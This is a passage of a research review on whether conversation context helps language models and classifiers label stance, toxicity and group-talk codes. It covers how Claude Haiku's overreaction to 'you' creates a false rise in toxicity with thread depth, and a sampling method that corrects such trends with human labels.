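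Xiang and colleagues' figures don't fit well with their claim that irrelevant messages cause the losses. GPT-4o-mini classified 55% of the earlier messages in the Biden threads as off topic, against 19% in the Tesla threads. Yet adding the conversation raised F1 on Biden for all five models and lowered it on Tesla for four of them. On-topic messages may be the bigger problem, because they contain opinions that a model can mistake for the last writer's.

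Models trained on labelled examples gained more consistently from context. Niu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *MT2-CSD*, trained ten kinds of classifier on an expanded version of the same Reddit collection, with and without the earlier messages. All ten did better with the earlier messages, by 3.55 points on average. Training may have taught them to use the conversation, but they could also have learned the order of the labels, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

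### Deeper replies

In the rumour experiments, the value of earlier messages did not grow with the depth of a reply, although one might expect it to if those messages were essential. On tweets at least five replies below the opening one, the branch LSTM scored 0.286 and logistic regression with thread features scored 0.290.

Language models often do worse further down a thread. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C-MTCSD*, gave GPT-4 the conversation history for posts on the Chinese platform Weibo. Its F1 was lower at levels five and six of the thread than at the top two levels on all five topics, falling from 74.6 to 30.0 on ready-made meals.

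The decline is milder in newer models. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested several of these on 2,584 other Weibo conversations from *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2025). The annotators of that data considered the conversation and its speakers, and they agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.83).

| Messages in the conversation | Conversations | GPT-5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Jev |
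|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 445 | 79.7 | 74.8 | 57.0 |
| 3 | 877 | 75.0 | 70.4 | 57.5 |
| 4 | 585 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 351 | 68.2 | 70.0 | 54.6 |
| 6 or more | 281 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 54.0 |

GPT-5.6 scored about 11 points lower on the longest conversations than on two-message ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored about five points lower. Neither model's score fell much further beyond four messages. The models always received the full history, so these scores don't show whether the history helped. Scores may have fallen because longer conversations contain harder messages.

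The comparison with Jev, the commercial classifier that also labelled agreement in the Danish and English replies, is weak evidence that the surrounding discussion helped. On separate English texts with no conversation, Jev and GPT-5.6 scored almost the same (77.9 and 78.1). On the Weibo conversations, Jev scored 15 points lower than GPT-5.6. It confused support with opposition 373 times, compared with 35 for GPT-5.6. A model that misreads who is answering whom would be likely to make this kind of error, although the change from English to Chinese could also explain some of the gap.

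A model can understand both messages and still choose the wrong label. In *MMDS-Bench*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to explain an illustrated post, its reply and the relation between them, then had other language models grade the explanations from 1 to 5. GPT-5.1's explanations averaged 4.89 for the post and 4.80 for the reply, but 4.04 for the relation.

### Giving the classifier the wrong conversation

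The most direct way to find out what a classifier uses from a thread is to alter the thread in a controlled way and measure how much of the gain from context remains. *Enriching Speech Emotion Representations with Conversational Context* (2026), a study of emotion in recorded speech, describes three such tests. The first replaces the true context with a continuous stretch of another conversation between the same speakers. The second uses a random mixture of utterances from their other conversations, and the third keeps the original utterances but shuffles them. The speakers and recording conditions stay the same, so neither can explain a drop in performance in the first two tests.

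The same idea could separate the two kinds of gain in rumour threads. However, replacing the earlier tweets with an unrelated thread removes the information about what the reply means and also disturbs the order of the labels. A researcher could keep that order by swapping each earlier tweet for one with the same label from a different rumour.

| Change to the earlier messages | What stays | What a surviving gain would suggest |
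|---|---|---|
| Use messages from an unrelated thread | Amount of text and position in the thread | The classifier benefits from position or extra input |
| Shuffle the right messages | Their content | The order of the messages matters little |
| Swap each for a message with the same label from another rumour | The order of the labels | The classifier has learned label patterns |

If the gain disappears even in the last test, which keeps the order of the labels, the classifier was probably using the content of the earlier messages. The test needs a full run with the true thread for comparison. Gains on denials should be scored separately, since comments will otherwise dominate the result.

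Changing the context only at test time can make context seem more important than it is. *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding* (2020) compares shuffling dialogues in training, in testing and in both. Performance fell most when the classifier was trained on ordered dialogues and tested on shuffled ones. Some of that drop presumably came from the unfamiliar input, so a trained classifier should also be retrained on the altered threads.

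Xiang and colleagues ran a test close to this when evaluating their own method, which follows the advice to use context only for difficult messages. The method begins with the last message alone and stops there if the model's confidence is high enough. Otherwise it adds the message being answered, has the model describe how the two relate on the topic, and asks for the stance again. It keeps an earlier message only if the model's confidence does not fall, and continues up the thread until that confidence is high enough or no messages remain.

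Averaged over the five models, the method reached a macro F1 of 54.8 on the Reddit threads, compared with 48.2 for the last message alone and 49.4 for the whole conversation. When the researchers picked the earlier messages at random, F1 fell by only 1.3 points, so about four fifths of the gain over the last message alone remained. The random messages came from the same thread, so they could still reveal the topic and the general mood. The instruction to spell out how messages relate to the topic may also have helped, whichever messages the model received. Running the method with messages from a different thread about the same topic would show how much of the gain depends on the actual conversation.

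## Claude and other models labelling 1.25 million news comments

Researchers also use toxicity classifiers to study how conversations develop, for example whether people get ruder as an argument goes on. If a classifier wrongly flags replies more often deep in a thread than near the top, toxicity will appear to rise even when it doesn't.

Many of these studies have relied on Perspective, made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) used it to label about 500 million comments from eight platforms. It found that longer conversations contain a larger share of toxic comments, but that this share stays roughly stable throughout a conversation.

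Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. It stopped accepting new users in February and won't directly help existing users switch to something else.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, so its closure affects a lot of research. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Perspective for scoring each text without the surrounding conversation, and Jigsaw for retraining the model without telling users. When other researchers rescored one collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can still study it after the shutdown.

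Language models are the obvious replacement, and Yue and Vance tested whether they give the same picture of conversations as human raters do.

### Measuring toxicity by depth

The data are 1,251,487 comments from Civil Comments, in 270,967 threads under 57,769 news articles. Crowd raters had judged each comment without seeing its parent. A comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic, and 7.6% of the comments meet this threshold.

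Seven language models classified comments as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, answering the same question as the raters. Two were commercial models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five were open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Haiku and the open-weight Qwen2.5 labelled every comment, while the others labelled the 60,668 comments on a 5% sample of the articles.

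A comment that starts a thread has depth 0, a reply to it has depth 1, a reply to that reply has depth 2, and so on. To see whether toxicity rises with depth, Yue and Vance fitted a straight line to the labels. Its slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)\,y_i}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

Here d_i is the depth of comment i (depths above 10 count as 10), d̄ is the average depth, and y_i is 1 if the comment has a toxic label and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying b by 100 gives the change in percentage points per level.

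By the crowd's labels, toxicity falls very slightly as a thread gets deeper, by 0.12 percentage points per level of replies. By Haiku's labels, it rises by 0.93 points per level. Between the opening comment and the fifth level of replies, this amounts to a 0.6-point fall by the crowd's labels and a 4.7-point rise by Haiku's. The rise is steeper by Sonnet's labels, at 1.24 points per level on the 5% sample.

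Haiku is stricter than the crowd and flags 22% of comments, but this doesn't explain the difference. When Yue and Vance matched that rate by flagging the 22% of comments with the largest shares of toxic votes from the raters, the crowd's slope was still slightly negative (−0.07). Differences between threads don't fully explain the rise either, because Haiku's slope was still 0.68 points higher than the crowd's when they compared only comments in the same thread.

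Haiku's labels also exaggerate the link between thread length and toxicity that Avalle and colleagues studied. Each time a thread doubles in length, its share of toxic comments rises by 0.15 points in the crowd's labels and by 1.93 points in Haiku's.

Perspective no longer accepts new users, so Yue and Vance instead used Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. Detoxify's slope was −0.04 at the threshold that Avalle and colleagues used for Perspective. A researcher who switches from Perspective to Haiku might therefore conclude that discussions have started to escalate when only the measuring tool has changed.

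### The effect of "you"

Most of the false rise comes from the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. When a single human rater was compared with the majority of the other raters, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku's false positives rose with the number of second-person words in both short and long comments, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

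People say "you" more often deeper in a thread, because they are answering somebody. A second-person word appears in 23% of non-toxic comments that open a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. A model that overreacts to "you" will therefore make more mistakes deeper in a thread. Among comments with the same number of second-person words, the difference between Haiku's slope and the crowd's was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

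That comparison doesn't show whether the word itself matters, since people who say "you" may also disagree more or ask more pointed questions. Yue and Vance therefore replaced "you" with "they" or "them" in all 24,116 comments of the 5% sample that contained a second-person word, and had Haiku label both versions. In this batch, Haiku's slope exceeded the crowd's by 1.23 points with the original comments and by 0.40 with the edited ones. Changing the pronouns removed two thirds of the false rise overall and all of it within threads.

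The reverse edit, replacing "they" with "you" in clearly non-toxic replies, raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%. Haiku labelled one comment toxic when it recommended that "you also read this awesome article", but not toxic with "they" in place of "you".

Some examples are less innocent. No rater objected to "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", but it is impolite, and changing "you" to "they" makes it less of an attack on the reader. Human raters did not judge the edited comments, so some of the change in Haiku's labels may reflect a real change in tone. The replacement rule also produces some broken English, such as "I bet them're wrong". To check whether this affected the result, Yue and Vance had Sonnet paraphrase a smaller set of comments, once keeping "you" and once using the third person, and got much the same result.

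Yue and Vance looked separately at comments that no rater had labelled toxic, insulting, threatening or anything similar. Haiku flagged 8% of those with no second-person words and 43% of those with four or more. This makes it harder to argue that Haiku detects real hostility that the raters missed.

Haiku also flagged harmless comments on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages more often when they contained "you". The difference was 3 to 8 percentage points when the prompt asked about the kind of abuse that the human labels recorded. A second-person word made no difference in conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless messages address the other party anyway.

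### Showing the model the parent comment

Haiku did worse when Yue and Vance also gave it the parent comment, even though the parent should help with this error by showing whom "you" refers to and, often, that the reply is an ordinary answer. Haiku flagged 30.9% of replies instead of 22.4%, and its agreement with the crowd fell from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.18. Among replies, the gap between Haiku's slope and the crowd's grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points.

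These figures alone are weak evidence against context, because the crowd had not seen the parent comments. A fairer test uses the 9,903 replies in the data for which Xenos and colleagues collected new labels from raters who saw the parent. These raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, although some of the drop may be because the raters were different people. Their labels gave a slope of −0.13, while Haiku's labels with the parent gave +1.92, a gap of 2.05 points.

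Haiku flagged 30.4% of these replies. Even if it caught every reply that the raters considered toxic, only about 4% of its flags would be right by their standard. Seeing the parent comment seems to have made people more lenient and Haiku less lenient, but Yue and Vance don't give Haiku's slope on this set without the parent. The result shows that Haiku made a very large error even with the context, but not how much the context contributed to that error.

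Changing the pronouns also helped less when Haiku was given the parent comment. Among replies where either comment addressed somebody, editing the reply removed 15% of the false rise, and editing both comments removed 25%. The rest of the rise came from exchanges where both people said "you". Haiku wrongly flagged 36% of non-toxic replies in these exchanges at the first level and 50% at the fifth level or deeper. Changing the pronouns in both comments lowered these rates only to 30% and 41%.

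So something else in these exchanges affected Haiku's labels. Yue and Vance don't identify it, but it could plausibly be disagreement. Two people who keep answering each other directly are often arguing, and the parent comment makes the argument visible. It can help a human reader see that the reply is a normal part of a debate, but Haiku may treat the debate itself as a sign of hostility. Similarly, in the Firefox experiment, most prompts with the issue description led Llama-3 to label more comments as solutions.

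Haiku also seems to have judged replies by contrast with their parent comments. Showing it the parent raised the share of toxic replies it flagged from 65% to 73% when the parent was civil, but only from 68% to 69% when the parent was toxic.

The effect of including the parent comment varied between models. Sonnet's false rise among replies barely changed (1.41 points without the parent and 1.42 with it). Qwen2.5 barely distorted the slope without the parent, but distorted it by 0.72 points when the parent was included.

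The prompt may be part of the problem. It described the parent comment as "shown first for context" and instructed the models to rate only the reply, but didn't explain how to use the parent. Yue and Vance tried several improved prompts for Haiku, but only without the parent. The last column shows how far Haiku's slope exceeded the crowd's on the 5% sample.

| Prompt for Haiku, without the parent | Comments flagged | Kappa with the crowd | Gap in slope |
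|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 22.2% | 0.25 | +1.24 |
| Says that addressing someone is not by itself toxic | 20.4% | 0.25 | +1.50 |
| Instructions written in the third person | 22.6% | 0.24 | +1.31 |
| Eight labelled examples | 22.8% | 0.27 | +1.53 |
| Sixteen labelled examples | 26.3% | 0.24 | +1.58 |
| Extended thinking before the answer | 24.0% | 0.23 | +2.07 |

None of these prompts reduced the gap. The direct warning about "you" lowered the number of flags but made the slope steeper, so it must have removed a larger share of the flags from comments near the top of threads. Extended thinking made the false rise much worse. An instruction about how to use the parent comment might still work, since it would address a different mistake, but these results are a reason to test it first.

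The models also never received a whole thread, so they could miss that two people had been joking with each other. The only commercial models in the experiment were Claude models. GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 might handle the parent comment better, as might a smaller model fine-tuned on labels from raters who had seen it.

### Errors that follow the thread

A high error rate doesn't by itself create a false trend. If a model makes mistakes equally often at every depth, its errors only flatten the real trend. Yue and Vance separate this harmless kind of distortion from the kind that can invent a trend:

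$$b_{\text{model}} - b_{\text{crowd}} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} - 1)\,b_{\text{crowd}} + S_{\text{FP}} + S_{\text{TP}}$$

TPR, or recall, is the share of toxic comments the model flags, and FPR is the share of non-toxic comments it flags. The first term is the effect of errors that do not vary with depth. S_FP measures how much false positives rise or fall with depth, and S_TP measures the same for the toxic comments the model flags.

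When S_FP and S_TP are both zero, the model's slope is the crowd's slope multiplied by TPR − FPR. Haiku's TPR is 0.651 and its FPR is 0.188, so errors that ignored depth would have shrunk the crowd's slope from −0.12 to about −0.06. They could not have turned a fall into a rise. The first term therefore contributes only 0.06 points to Haiku's gap of 1.05. False positives that rise with depth contribute 0.94, or about 90% of the total, and S_TP contributes 0.04. (The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.)

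The flattening can matter more where the real trend is strong. In a set of Reddit threads, the share of hateful comments fell by 2.52 points per level according to human annotators, but by only 1.19 points according to Haiku. A study based on Haiku's labels would find the correct direction but only about half of the effect.

An example from the paper shows how small changes in a model's error rate can create a false trend. Suppose each depth from 0 to 6 has the same number of comments, and 10% of them are toxic. A model finds 80% of the toxic comments at every depth. It also wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic comments at depth 0, and this rate rises by one percentage point per level to 11% at depth 6.

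At depth 0, the model correctly flags 8% of all comments (80% of the 10% that are toxic) and wrongly flags 4.5% (5% of the other 90%), for a total of 12.5%. At depth 6, it still correctly flags 8% but wrongly flags 9.9%, for a total of 17.9%. Its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level, although the real rate stays at 10%.

### Why overall agreement does not reveal the error

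Across all depths, the model in this example agrees with the gold labels on 90.8% of comments. Chance would produce 77.8%, so Cohen's kappa is 0.58. Kappa would be exactly the same if the same number of false positives fell in different places:

| False positive rate, depth 0 → depth 6 | Comments flagged, depth 0 → depth 6 | Slope | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 11% | 12.5% → 17.9% | +0.9 | 0.58 |
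| 8% → 8% | 15.2% → 15.2% | 0 | 0.58 |
| 11% → 5% | 17.9% → 12.5% | −0.9 | 0.58 |

Kappa, precision, recall and F1 depend only on how many comments of each kind the model gets right or wrong, and these totals are identical in all three rows. A researcher who validates a model on a few hundred random comments therefore can't tell from these scores which of the three trends the model will produce.

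Even a model with very high agreement can get the slope badly wrong. Yue and Vance prove that a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many news comments as the crowd does could produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65. The extremes require errors that fall where they distort the slope most, which is unlikely in a real model. But among the tested models, the one with the best kappa can have the worst slope. In the comparison below, each model flags about as many comments as the crowd.

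| Model | Kappa with the crowd | Gap in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | +0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | +0.39 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.30 | +0.26 |
| Granite 3.1, 8 billion | 0.30 | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.24 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.21 | +0.19 |

The two Claude models agree best with the crowd but distort the slope most. They also had a different prompt, which asked for a rating from 0 to 100, so these results don't cleanly rank the models. Both Claude models' gaps are about a third of their earlier size. Sonnet's gap shrank because it flags fewer comments here, but most of Haiku's reduction came with the new prompt. All seven models still overreacted to "you", flagging non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none.

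Higher agreement, measured by kappa, usually went with a smaller distortion across all the language models and older classifiers that Yue and Vance tested, and no model with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a trend. Two small classifiers reached 0.71 on the news comments, with slopes of −0.14 and −0.15. Both had trained partly on labels from the same raters, so these results probably overstate how well they perform. Even so, a fine-tuned classifier may well be the better choice for someone who already has many labelled comments.

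A standard correction for labelling errors makes Haiku's result worse. It divides the measured slope by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which undoes the flattening caused by errors that are equally common at every depth. But it also magnifies the effect of errors whose rate changes with depth, and it raises Haiku's slope from +0.93 to +2.02. Checking the model's agreement separately at each depth would be more useful because it would reveal a rise in false positives.

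### Correcting the trend with a sample of human labels

Yue and Vance propose Threadsafe, a method that estimates the trend human raters would have found if they had labelled every comment. The language model's labels contribute to the estimate but don't determine it.

The method first collects a small pilot sample of human labels and uses it to train a simple statistical model. This model predicts whether raters would call a comment toxic, based on the language model's answer, the scores of some cheaper classifiers and the comment's place in the conversation. The method then picks more comments for people to label over four rounds, improving the predictions after each one. It is more likely to pick comments whose labels are hard to predict and comments far from the average depth, which affect the slope most.

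Leaving out the details of the rounds, the estimate of the slope is

$$\hat b = \sum_i w_i\,p_i + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{w_i\,(z_i - p_i)}{\pi_i}$$

The first sum, over all comments, gives the slope calculated from the predictions. Here p_i is the predicted probability that comment i is toxic, and w_i is the comment's weight in the slope formula, which is (d_i − d̄) divided by the sum of all the squared differences. The second sum, over the sample S that people labelled, adds the difference between each human label z_i and the prediction, divided by the probability π_i that the comment would be selected. A comment with a 1 in 100 chance of selection therefore represents 100 comments.

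If the predictions are too high for deep replies, the human labels there will be lower on average, and the second sum will lower the slope by the right amount. This correction works however bad the language model is, because the researcher knows the selection probabilities. Bad predictions only make the estimate less precise.

Yue and Vance tested the method by simulation on collections in which people had already labelled every comment, so the right answer was known. They ran 500 trials for each of 55 combinations of classifier and collection, at several sample sizes. With 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer 94.9% of the time on average, and at least 91.6% of the time in every combination. They did about as well with 250 labels. For PPI++, an existing method that samples comments uniformly, the figure fell as low as 55% with 250 labels, mostly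 when estimating how toxicity changes with thread length. A uniform sample contains too few comments from short threads, which strongly affect that estimate.

The number of human labels needed depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. For the depth slope on the news comments, the typical margin of error was 1.34 points with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels are therefore enough to rule out Haiku's slope of +0.93, but even 8,000 are too few to distinguish the crowd's slope of −0.12 from no trend. Measuring how strongly toxic comments attract toxic replies takes more labels, because people have to label both comments in a pair. On the news comments, detecting a model's error in that measure usually took 8,000 to 16,000 labels, and some errors remained undetected even then.

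Each of these labels also combines the judgements of four raters, so 1,000 labels require 4,000 judgements. Using one rater per comment saves money but makes the intervals about one and a half times as wide.

The correction adjusts the trend but not the labels of individual comments, so it is useful to researchers but not to a moderator deciding on one reply. It also depends on what the raters could see. If they judge comments without the parent, the corrected trend describes how toxic the comments look on their own. This seems to matter little for the depth slope, since raters with and without the parent both found a slight fall. It matters more for the link between toxic comments and toxic replies. Among the relabelled comments, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a civil one when raters couldn't see the parent, and 3.36 times as likely when they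 could.

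## Coding what people say in team and group talk

Researchers who study teamwork and learning label transcripts of group talk, a job they call qualitative coding. They write a codebook that defines each category, or code, with examples, then go through the transcript and give each utterance the codes that fit. Unlike replies on a news site, the utterances come with no record of what they answer, and many are only a word or two long. Coding takes people a long time, so researchers are trying to get language models to do it.

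Short utterances are often hard to interpret without the surrounding talk. "I'll get it" sounds like someone taking on a task, but only the line before it shows whether "it" is an oxygen mask or a ringing phone. "Okay" can accept an instruction, show that the speaker is listening or open a new topic. Transcripts also leave out how the word sounded. Gravano, Benus and colleagues (2007), in *On the role of context and prosody in the interpretation of 'okay'*, found that the surrounding talk was a better predictor of how listeners understood the word than its sound was.

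### Nursing students in a simulated emergency

For *Scalable LLM-based Coding of Dialogue in Healthcare Simulation*, Garces, Fernandez-Nieto and colleagues (2026) recorded 35 teams of four nursing students caring for manikins in a mock hospital ward. Two students start the shift, and two more join when a patient gets worse and a colleague calls for help. A discussion with a teacher follows immediately, so the codes are only useful if they are ready within minutes. Hospitals also often restrict cloud services, so the researchers used a fairly small model that runs on a local server, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

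The researchers used six codes: allocating a task, handing a patient over to newcomers, sharing information, escalating (saying that the team needs more help), questioning and acknowledging. Two researchers coded a sample of 756 utterances and reached a kappa above 0.7 on every code, then one of them coded the rest. Of the 11,647 utterances, 4,057 had at least one code, and the researchers tested the model only on these. This made classification easier than in a real debriefing, where the model would also have to leave thousands of irrelevant remarks uncoded.

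All four prompts defined the codes and gave three examples of each. The second prompt added decision rules, such as coding "I will..." as task allocation. The third kept the rules and told the model to consider the three preceding utterances. The fourth had the rules and gave the speaker and receiver of each utterance, for example "primary nurse 1". Garces and colleagues ran each prompt on one utterance at a time and on batches of 10 to 70. The table shows macro F1.

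| Utterances per prompt | Definitions and examples | With rules | Rules and three preceding utterances | Rules, speaker and receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 70 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

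Naming the speaker and receiver gave the best score, but only when the model coded one utterance at a time. The prompt that mentions preceding utterances scored almost the same at every batch size up to 40, while the prompt with only the rules had lost 11 points by then. Garces and colleagues conclude that decision rules make a prompt more robust to large batches, but their results support this only up to batches of about 30. From 50 upwards, the plain prompt outscored two of the three prompts with rules, and at 70 it outscored all three.

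The scores for each code show where the preceding utterances might have helped.

| Code | Rules, one at a time | Rules and preceding, one at a time | Speaker and receiver, one at a time | Rules, batches of 40 | Rules and preceding, batches of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Acknowledging | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Escalation | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
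| Task allocation | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Sharing information | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Handover | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

When the model labelled one utterance at a time, including the preceding utterances helped much only for task allocation. Results for acknowledging hardly changed, although "okay" is a standard example of a word that needs context. This is probably because almost any "okay" in this data counts as an acknowledgement, whatever it answers. The codebook's only criterion is whether the speaker has registered something, which a model can usually identify from the word alone.

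Handover is the opposite case. "We have Jack here" is a handover if the listener has just walked in, and otherwise it's ordinary information. Garces and colleagues think the model needed more of the conversation to apply this code. The three preceding utterances do seem too few, since a newcomer may have arrived well before them. But the speaker and receiver labels didn't help either, though they should have shown when a nurse was briefing a newcomer. Some of the difficulty probably comes from the overlap between the handover and information codes.

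### Why the nursing test says little about context

The prompt with preceding utterances also contained a new rule, "If uncertainty is below 95%, leave labels as 0", where "uncertainty" presumably means confidence. On either reading, the rule should lower recall because the model would assign fewer labels. But recall was higher with this prompt than with the rules alone (0.58 against 0.42 in batches of 40), while precision was the same. The new rule is therefore unlikely to explain the higher recall, although it may have changed the model's reasoning in some less obvious way.

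The batches cause a bigger problem. If a batch of 40 keeps the utterances in order, the prompt includes the three preceding utterances for 37 of them, whether or not the instructions mention this context. In that case, the 11-point difference at that batch size can't come mainly from access to the context. It may come from the instruction to use it, which perhaps kept the model working through the list line by line.

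Only the single-utterance prompts allow a comparison between a model given the preceding lines and one without them, and the difference there is one point. Even this comparison includes the confidence rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the preceding lines. If the researchers took those lines from the 4,057 coded utterances, nearly two thirds of the conversation was also missing, and the line before an "okay" might not be the one it answered.

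What the experiment does measure well is the price of speed. With the preceding-utterance prompt, coding one session took almost 48 minutes one utterance at a time, but about 2 minutes and 14 seconds in batches of 20, with the same macro F1 of 0.61. This is the combination that Garces and colleagues recommend for debriefings. Energy use by the graphics card fell by the same 95%, from 652 to 31 in the paper's units. (The paper gives these figures in joules, but 652 joules over 48 minutes would be a quarter of a watt. In kilojoules, it comes to about 228 watts, a normal load for a graphics card.)

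### Do large batches always do harm?

In the nursing data, large batches mainly caused the model to leave codes out. With the rules prompt, recall fell from 0.59 for single utterances to 0.12 for batches of 70, while precision fell from 0.67 to 0.51. The model had to return seven zeros or ones for every utterance, so a batch of 70 needed 490 of them in the right order. Skipped lines or rows of zeros are a more likely explanation than codes given to the wrong lines, which should have lowered precision about as much as recall. The prompt with speakers and receivers also took half as long as the others at this size, which is consistent with the model writing less.

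Other models can handle far larger batches. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs by classifying one text at a time* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models with up to 1,000 tweets in one prompt. With 100 tweets, six of the eight stayed within 2 percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets, at less than a fifth of the cost. The exceptions were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, small models that reason before answering, which lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches. The version of DeepSeek-R1 in the nursing test was also a small reasoning model, which may partly explain its result.

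Pipal and colleagues also tested the effect of prompt length separately from the effect of how much the prompt asks for. Accuracy fell when they asked for 25 labels per tweet instead of 4, but not when they padded the 4-label prompt to the same length with background text. This is evidence against the idea that models do worse simply because a prompt is long, an explanation that also came up for the Firefox issue descriptions. The nursing prompts asked for several judgements about each utterance, which is closer to the condition that lowered accuracy.

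Several models sorted unrelated tweets by topic more accurately in larger batches, possibly because the other tweets showed them the range of topics. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Labelling one text at a time was not the most accurate choice in more than half of the configurations. So when batch labelling improves the scores on a conversation, the gain may not come from the model following the conversation. Shuffling utterances from different sessions into the same batch would test this.

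### Pairs of students building a model

*Using Large Language Models to Detect Socially Shared Regulation of Collaborative Learning* (Zhang, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of neighbouring talk. The researchers recorded 36 high-school students who worked in pairs to program the motion of a truck. The students said things like "put that block there", which are unclear without the screen or the earlier conversation. The researchers divided the sessions into 394 segments, each covering work on one part of the program, and trained small neural networks to recognise seven codes. The networks received embeddings of either the segment alone or the segment with the two before and the two after it.

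Average AUC was 0.650 without the neighbouring segments and 0.640 with them, where 0.5 is guessing. This average conceals large differences between the codes.

| Code | Segment alone | With two segments on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.504 | 0.671 |
| Reflecting | 0.516 | 0.546 |
| Enacting (carrying out a plan) | 0.675 | 0.611 |
| Enacting and planning | 0.729 | 0.686 |
| Enacting and monitoring | 0.680 | 0.571 |
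| Receiving help from a researcher | 0.624 | 0.590 |
| Off-topic talk | 0.825 | 0.809 |

When the surrounding discussion was included, labelling of planning improved from about chance to a usable level, but labelling of five of the other six codes got worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the surrounding talk gives clues to what the students intend. That is plausible, because a plan is easier to recognise once the students have carried it out. If that is the reason, a system giving live feedback couldn't match this result, because it wouldn't have the later messages.

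Padding could also explain this. At the start of a session, there are no earlier segments, so the researchers filled the gap with padding. If students do most of their planning early on, a network could use the padding alone to predict that a segment is planning.

The losses are easier to explain, because the added segments made the input five times as long and 394 examples are few for learning which parts to ignore. Context also had little chance to help, because researchers labelled each segment from a summary of its own talk and on-screen actions, not from the segments around it. The experiment therefore falls largely in the row of the earlier two-by-two table where annotators judge the target without its context.

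### Marking who answers whom

Taking two segments on each side is a crude way to choose context, because people in a group don't always answer the last thing somebody said. Two conversations can run at once, or a student can return to a point from a minute ago. Ravi, David and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis*, tried to separate such talk into threads before coding it. Their 12 transcripts contained 2,365 utterances and were mostly of high-school students analysing data with an AI agent called Oscar, whose replies often came late. In the other transcripts, two adults and a different agent decided what to save from a sinking ship.

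The researchers wrote a guidebook for linking each utterance to the one it answers or continues. A coder starts with the previous line and works backwards until one fits, up to a set limit. If none fits, the utterance starts a new thread. When a speaker carries on after somebody else's bare "yeah", coders skip the "yeah" and link the new line to the speaker's earlier one. An utterance that does two things can have two links. Using somebody's name doesn't prove that the speaker is answering that person's last remark.

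After practising on three transcripts, the coders reached a kappa of 0.89 on the fourth. This is impressive, given that Ravi and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreement on the threads of a conversation was as low as 15%. Most links were short, with an average of 1.28 turns between an utterance and the one it answered, and a maximum of 13. More than half of the utterances (1,325) had no link.

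GPT-4.1 did very poorly when it had to link all the utterances in a transcript at once, with a kappa of 0.10. Kappa rose to 0.67 when the model received only the latest ten utterances, with the links made so far, and had to link just the last one. Windows of 20 and 30 utterances did no better. On a subset that the researchers examined more closely, the model linked questions and answers almost as people did (0.90), but it had trouble when speakers resumed their own point (0.43) or changed the subject (0.26).

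### Do the links improve the coding?

The codes in this study describe how group members respond to one another: agreeing, building on an idea, chatting, differing and eliciting a response. Ravi and colleagues measured the effect of the links only for eliciting, because their coders disagreed too much about some of the other codes.

| Code | Agreement between human coders (kappa) | Effect of links on GPT-4.1 |
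|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Build on | 0.49 | Not tested |
| Chat | 0.76 | Not tested |
| Differ | 0.66 | Not tested |
| Elicit | 0.88 | Tested |

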